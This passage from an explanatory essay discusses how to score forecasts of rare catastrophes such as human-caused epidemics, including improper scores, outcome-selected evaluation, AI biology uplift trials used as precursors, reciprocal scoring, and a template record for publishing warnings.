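One of the scores it used worked like a betting pool. In every cell, each forecaster splits a one-unit bet between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" in proportion to their stated probabilities. The forecasters then share the pool in proportion to how much each bet on the outcome that occurred. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper when three or more forecasters take part.

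The problem is that each forecaster's reward depends on what the others say. Suppose the true risk is 1.5%, and the three forecasters in the pool say 0.3%, 1.5% and 6%:

| Forecast | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | +0.010 |
| 1.5% (correct) | +0.005 |
| 6% | –0.015 |

The forecaster who said 6% has bet too much on an event that rarely happens, and whoever bet least on it collects most of the money. The forecaster who said 0.3% therefore earns twice as much as the one who was right. If most of the other forecasts had been too low, forecasters would have earned more by exaggerating the risk.

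The betting score is proper with only two forecasters, but seismologists could still misuse it by comparing each forecaster separately with a reference forecast. Serafini and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake. One forecaster gave the correct probability, another gave a third of that, and the reference forecast was five times too high. The betting score clearly favoured the wrong forecaster 33% of the time and almost never favoured the right one.

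The proper scores almost never favoured the wrong forecaster, but they usually produced no clear winner. Serafini and colleagues declared a winner only if the confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. There was no clear winner in 79% of cases with the Brier score and 70% with the logarithmic score. When the lower forecast was correct, there was no clear winner in 85% of cases with either score.

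About ten earthquakes were expected during that experiment. At 1.5% a year, it would take about 670 years to expect ten epidemics. Serafini and colleagues recommend treating "no preference" as a useful result, because it shows either that the forecasts perform about equally well or that more data are needed. They also recommend working out before an experiment whether it is likely to produce enough events to tell the forecasts apart. An experiment on epidemic forecasts would nearly always be likely to produce too few.

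### The forecaster's dilemma

People mostly look at forecasts after something has gone wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines such as "He told us so" from coverage of the 2008 financial crisis, when newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. If people check forecasts only after disasters, forecasters do best by always predicting disaster, and those who give honest probabilities look worse.

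Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with three simulated forecasters. One made the best possible prediction each time, one always predicted the long-run average, and an "extremist" took the best possible prediction and deliberately added a large constant. Their average squared errors were:

| Forecaster | All cases | Only the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
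| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist was by far the worst overall and the best on the extreme cases.

If people score only the years with an epidemic, the expected Brier score q(1 – p)² + (1 – q)p² loses its second term. The remaining term, q(1 – p)², is smallest when p is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who said every January that an epidemic was certain would therefore get a perfect score. Over all years, with a true risk of 1.5%, that person's average Brier score would be about 67 times as bad as an honest forecaster's.

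The same thing happened with real economic forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The best model over the whole period did worse than a simpler one when they looked only at the tenth or so of quarters with the lowest growth or highest inflation. In the high-inflation quarters, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

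In Denrell and Fang's study of economists surveyed by The Wall Street Journal, those who did best at predicting extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall. A famous correct prediction of a crash may therefore be a reason to trust someone less, at least until you have seen their other predictions.

The dilemma is weaker when events are easy to predict, because a good forecaster will have predicted most of the disasters that occurred. Earthquakes, recessions and human-caused epidemics are not easy to predict.

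Lerch and colleagues think the only remedy is to score every case. Evaluators can safely group cases by forecast, for example by checking how often an epidemic followed a forecast of 1% to 2%, but not by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the same point about shops. If managers review the sales forecast only on days when the strawberries run out by noon, even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low.

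### Counting only the false alarms

Critics who list a warner's false alarms make the opposite mistake. Scoring only the years without a catastrophe leaves only the second term of the expected Brier score, (1 – q)p². That term is smallest when p is zero, so a forecaster who never warns gets the best score.

This mistake is milder, provided that people use a proper score. An honest 1.5% forecaster loses to someone who says zero by only 0.0002 points a year, but loses to the person who always predicts an epidemic by 0.97 points in every epidemic year. Quiet years are also most of the record. In 86% of decades at 1.5% a year there is no epidemic to leave out, so a critic who counts only quiet years gets the same result as someone who counts everything. (If people count false alarms instead of using a score, the mistake is not mild at all.)

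This problem is harder to avoid, though, because a short record leaves out the disasters by itself. Statisticians often use the Diebold–Mariano test to decide whether one forecaster's scores are significantly better than another's. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, simulated two forecasters who gave ranges meant to contain the outcome 99% of the time. One gave narrower, less cautious ranges, but both scored equally well in the long run. Over 250 rounds, the test should have wrongly favoured the less cautious forecaster in 2.5% of trials, but it did so in 12%. The error rate was more than double the intended rate whenever the narrower ranges were expected to miss fewer than 25 times. At 1.5% a year, 25 epidemics would take about 1,700 years.

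Coelho found a similar pattern in forecasts of large losses on seven stock markets. When the test favoured the less cautious model over 250 trading days, the rest of the record contradicted it 18% of the time, compared with 7% when it favoured the more cautious model. (Another version of the test, which allows for a few rare and very large differences in score, removed most of this bias.)

Coelho recommends that anyone who ranks forecasters of rare events also report how many informative events the ranking is based on, which is zero after ten years without an epidemic.

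## Scoring warnings without waiting for the catastrophe

An evaluator who warns of an epidemic can also make predictions that people can check within a year or two. For example, if AI is making human-caused epidemics more likely, it should also be helping more beginners succeed at laboratory work. Their success would be a *precursor*, an observable event that happens more often than the catastrophe and should become more common if the catastrophe is becoming more likely.

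### The novice trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use leading AI models, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

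Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel of virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry and colleagues give the median answers:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
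| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All the groups expected AI to help more than it did. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts. There were only 17 of them, so this may partly be bad luck.

A trial like this can provide far more evidence than years of waiting. Suppose one person had predicted that 25% of the AI group would succeed and another had predicted 5%. Four out of 77 succeeded, which favours the 5% prediction by about 50,000 to 1. By comparison, ten years without an epidemic favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over 1.5% by only 1.13 to 1.

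The trial gives much weaker evidence about smaller effects. Its results are only about three times as likely if the true success rate is 5% as they are if it is 10%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, and with so few successes they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

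When FRI told its forecasters the trial's result, their median epidemic forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. But the middle half of that group's original estimates ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%, so people who were good at predicting the precursor still disagreed widely about the catastrophe.

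### What a precursor can miss

The result depends heavily on which precursor the evaluator picks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had novices work on biology problems at a computer, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. An evaluator who had predicted a large effect would look right by that measure but wrong by Active Site's. METR (2026) notes that o3 had already beaten 94% of virologists at troubleshooting, so test scores were a tempting precursor too. An evaluator therefore has to name the precursor before seeing any results and explain why it should track the risk.

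Results about AI also go out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect. FRI's forecasters, who answered before this analysis, expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

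David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University make a broader case for near-term predictions. Rode says that if you want people to believe your big predictions, "you first need to convince them that you can make little predictions." Their paper *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) collects 79 forecasts of climate apocalypse made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without an apocalypse. About 43% of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date.

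This is sensible, but the small predictions have to be ones that sceptics would not also make. If everyone expects next year's models to get better test scores, the warner gets no credit for predicting it. Suppose an evaluator gives a 30% chance that at least a quarter of the AI group will succeed in a repeat of the novice trial, and a critic gives 5%. If it happens, the result favours the evaluator by 6 to 1, slightly more than the 5 to 1 by which an epidemic would favour a 1.5% forecast over a 0.3% one. If it doesn't, the result favours the critic by about 1.4 to 1.

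Those ratios apply to the evaluator's view of AI and novices, and only indirectly to the epidemic estimate. Someone can predict smaller events well and still be wrong about the catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The AI experts and superforecasters had given very different chances of extinction from AI, and their similar scores on short-term questions give readers little help in choosing between those estimates.

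### Choosing questions that would change the estimate

An evaluator can make the link to the catastrophe explicit by publishing a conditional forecast for each possible result. These forecasts also help identify which questions are worth asking. The *value of information* of a question is how much its answer would change a forecaster's estimate on average, with each answer weighted by its probability.

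Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 1.5%, and is considering three questions that will have answers by the end of 2027. The numbers are invented:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Epidemic risk if "yes" | Epidemic risk if "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will police catch an amateur making a pandemic virus? | 0.1% | 20% | 1.48% | 0.04 points |
| Will at least 25% of novices with AI succeed in a repeat trial? | 30% | 3% | 0.86% | 0.90 points |
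| Will a new model beat the current record on a biology test? | 95% | 1.52% | 1.12% | 0.04 points |

An arrest would be the most alarming news, but it is so unlikely that the evaluator will probably learn nothing from asking about it. The evaluator has already allowed for a new record because one is very likely. The trial is by far the best question because its result is uncertain and either answer would matter.

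*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to find better questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for a probability of extinction and then for events that would substantially change it. The interviews produced 75 precise questions about such events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their extinction forecast if it happened or didn't.

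McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The difference was statistically significant despite the small sample.

Even so, the best question would settle only a small part of the argument. That question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. The superforecasters' answers implied that learning the outcome would remove about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question. The method also takes a lot of work, and nobody yet knows whether these forecasters will change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest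 checking when the first questions resolve in 2030.

People may disagree about which questions have answers that should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. An evaluator could choose such questions with a critic before publishing a warning, so that neither can later dismiss the result as irrelevant.

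### Paying people to predict each other

Some questions about a warning will never be answered, such as how much a particular safeguard reduced the risk. *Reciprocal scoring* is a way to grade forecasts on such questions. An organiser divides good forecasters into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and report honestly can best predict that median by estimating the true answer.

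*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. In theeexperiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win a bonus for accuracy under the Brier score, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The matching group was about as accurate as the Brier group, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range each person gave, the Brier group did slightly better.

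This is encouraging, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting a panel of known experts rather than a group of peers who were also trying to predict them. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 COVID-19 policies would affect deaths. Nobody could observe the true effects, so the study demonstrated the method without testing its accuracy.

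The main danger is that both groups make the same mistake. Before the novice trial's results, the virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters all overestimated how many people would succeed with AI. If FRI had paid the superforecasters to predict the virologists' median, it would have given them a reason to move from 16% towards 40%, though the actual figure was 5.2%. Choosing a panel with a better record would have reduced the error, but even the superforecasters' median was about three times the actual figure.

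Reciprocal scoring can also penalize a forecaster for reporting important evidence that others lack. If everyone else says 0.3% and one forecaster has seen a test result that justifies 1.5%, that forecaster earns the full reward for reporting 0.3% and less for reporting 1.5%. As a remedy, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But if the evidence is a confidential test inside an AI company, the other team may have no chance of finding it.

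*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the method for extreme risks because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. The method is probably most useful for getting a panel to take the work seriously once everyone has seen the evidence. Agreement between the groups shouldn't count as confirmation that the risk has risen.

### Revisions that should not be predictable

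Readers can also check whether an evaluator's estimates are consistent with each other over time. An evaluator who already knows they will be more worried next year should be more worried now.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith infers from this that you should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that your probability for an event will later rise *x*-fold. Someone who puts the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% should see at most a 1 in 5 chance of ever raising that to 1.5%. If they put that chance at 30%, their average future estimate would be at least 0.45%, so 0.3% would already be too low.

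Carlsmith had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the advanced AI it would require at 65%. Together these estimates implied a risk of about 8% if such AI arrived. But he realised he expected to be far more frightened when he saw such AI than an 8% risk would warrant, so his estimates were inconsistent with that expectation.

A forecaster can still know which way an estimate will probably move. In an example Carlsmith borrows from Katja Grace, you are in a boat and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream. You therefore have an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising your estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing one and lowering it to zero, which gives a weighted average of 8%.

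Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a statistical test for people who change their minds too much or too little. Write p for today's probability and p′ for the probability after the next piece of evidence. If the forecaster is consistent, the average of p′ is p, and it follows that

average of (p′ – p)² = p(1 – p) – average of p′(1 – p′)

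The left side measures how far the belief moves. The right side measures how much uncertainty the evidence removes, because p(1 – p) is largest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities that a repeat of the novice trial will find a large effect, and it doesn't:

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 0.090 | –0.030 |
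| 60% to 25% | 0.123 | 0.053 |
| 25% to 65% | 0.160 | –0.040 |
| 65% to 0% | 0.423 | 0.228 |
| Total | 0.795 | 0.210 |

The belief moved nearly four times as much as it should on average. One such sequence could be bad luck, but a forecaster who does this on question after question is overreacting to the news.

This test is nearly useless for the catastrophe itself. At 1.5% the uncertainty is about 0.015, and a change between 0.3% and 1.5% adds only 0.00014 to the movement. An evaluator could go back and forth between those two estimates about fifty times before the total movement looked excessive. Carlsmith's limit is much stricter. An estimate of 0.3% should have at most a 1 in 5 chance of climbing to 1.5%, so it should have at most a 1 in 125 chance of making that climb three times.

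Neither check works directly on most risk reports, because each report covers a new year or a new model. An evaluator could predict from the start that the yearly risk will be 0.3% in 2026, 0.8% in 2027 and 1.5% in 2028. These are forecasts of three different events, so the rise is consistent. A developer may also expect its next model to be more dangerous than the current one without having underestimated the current one.

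The evaluator can avoid this by choosing one event, such as an epidemic that starts in 2028, and updating the forecast for that event in every report. Once 2028 begins, the forecast should fall as less of the year remains. If the risk is still 1.5% a year and no epidemic has started by July, the chance for the rest of the year is about 0.75%. An evaluator who still says 1.5% has doubled the estimated rate and should explain why.

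Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Someone who says 0.3% in every report until the window opens, whatever the evidence, will never break Carlsmith's limit.

### Asking underwriters to price the story

Precursors and conditional forecasts only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify and assess more dangers. One team writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the teams repeat the process with new and improved scenarios.

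American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A federal programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind direction. But insurers only had to assume the bombing happened, so the exercise didn't test whether underwriters can judge the probability of an attack that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues support the rest of their proposal with a mathematical model, in which including imagined events gives better estimates than using past events alone. They accept that the process cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

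The total depends on how many scenarios the first team writes. If underwriters give ten separate scenarios a 0.04% chance each, the total is 0.4%. Ten more like them would bring it to 0.8%, though the world would be no more dangerous. To measure a rise in risk, the underwriters should estimate the chances of the same scenarios again each year and report any new ones separately.

Insurers usually learn from losing money, but these catastrophes are too rare for that. The underwriters' estimates are therefore a second opinion from people used to pricing disasters, and those estimates need checking against precursors like anyone else's.

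### A record to publish with each warning

An evaluator could combine these methods in a short record, and ask a critic to fill in the same entries before any results are known. This one is for the running example, with invented numbers:

> We published this warning on 1 January 2027. We will revise every entry on 1 July 2027 and 1 January 2028, and keep the old figures online. An outside reviewer holds the test results we can't publish and will decide whether each prediction came true. Underwriters give our ten written scenarios a combined 0.4% chance of happening in 2028, up from 0.1% for the same scenarios a year ago. We will withdraw this warning if our estimate for 2028 falls below 0.5%.

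| Entry | Evaluator | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people cause an epidemic that starts in 2028 and kills more than 100,000 | 1.5% (previously 0.3%) | 0.3% |
| Chance that at least 25% of novices with AI complete the core tasks in a repeat trial by the end of 2027 | 30% | 5% |
| Epidemic estimate if they do | 3% | 1% |
| Epidemic estimate if they don't | 0.86% | 0.26% |
| Chance of at least doubling the epidemic estimate before 2028 (50% at most) | 35% | 10% |
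| Prediction of a separate panel's median epidemic estimate | 0.8% | 0.4% |
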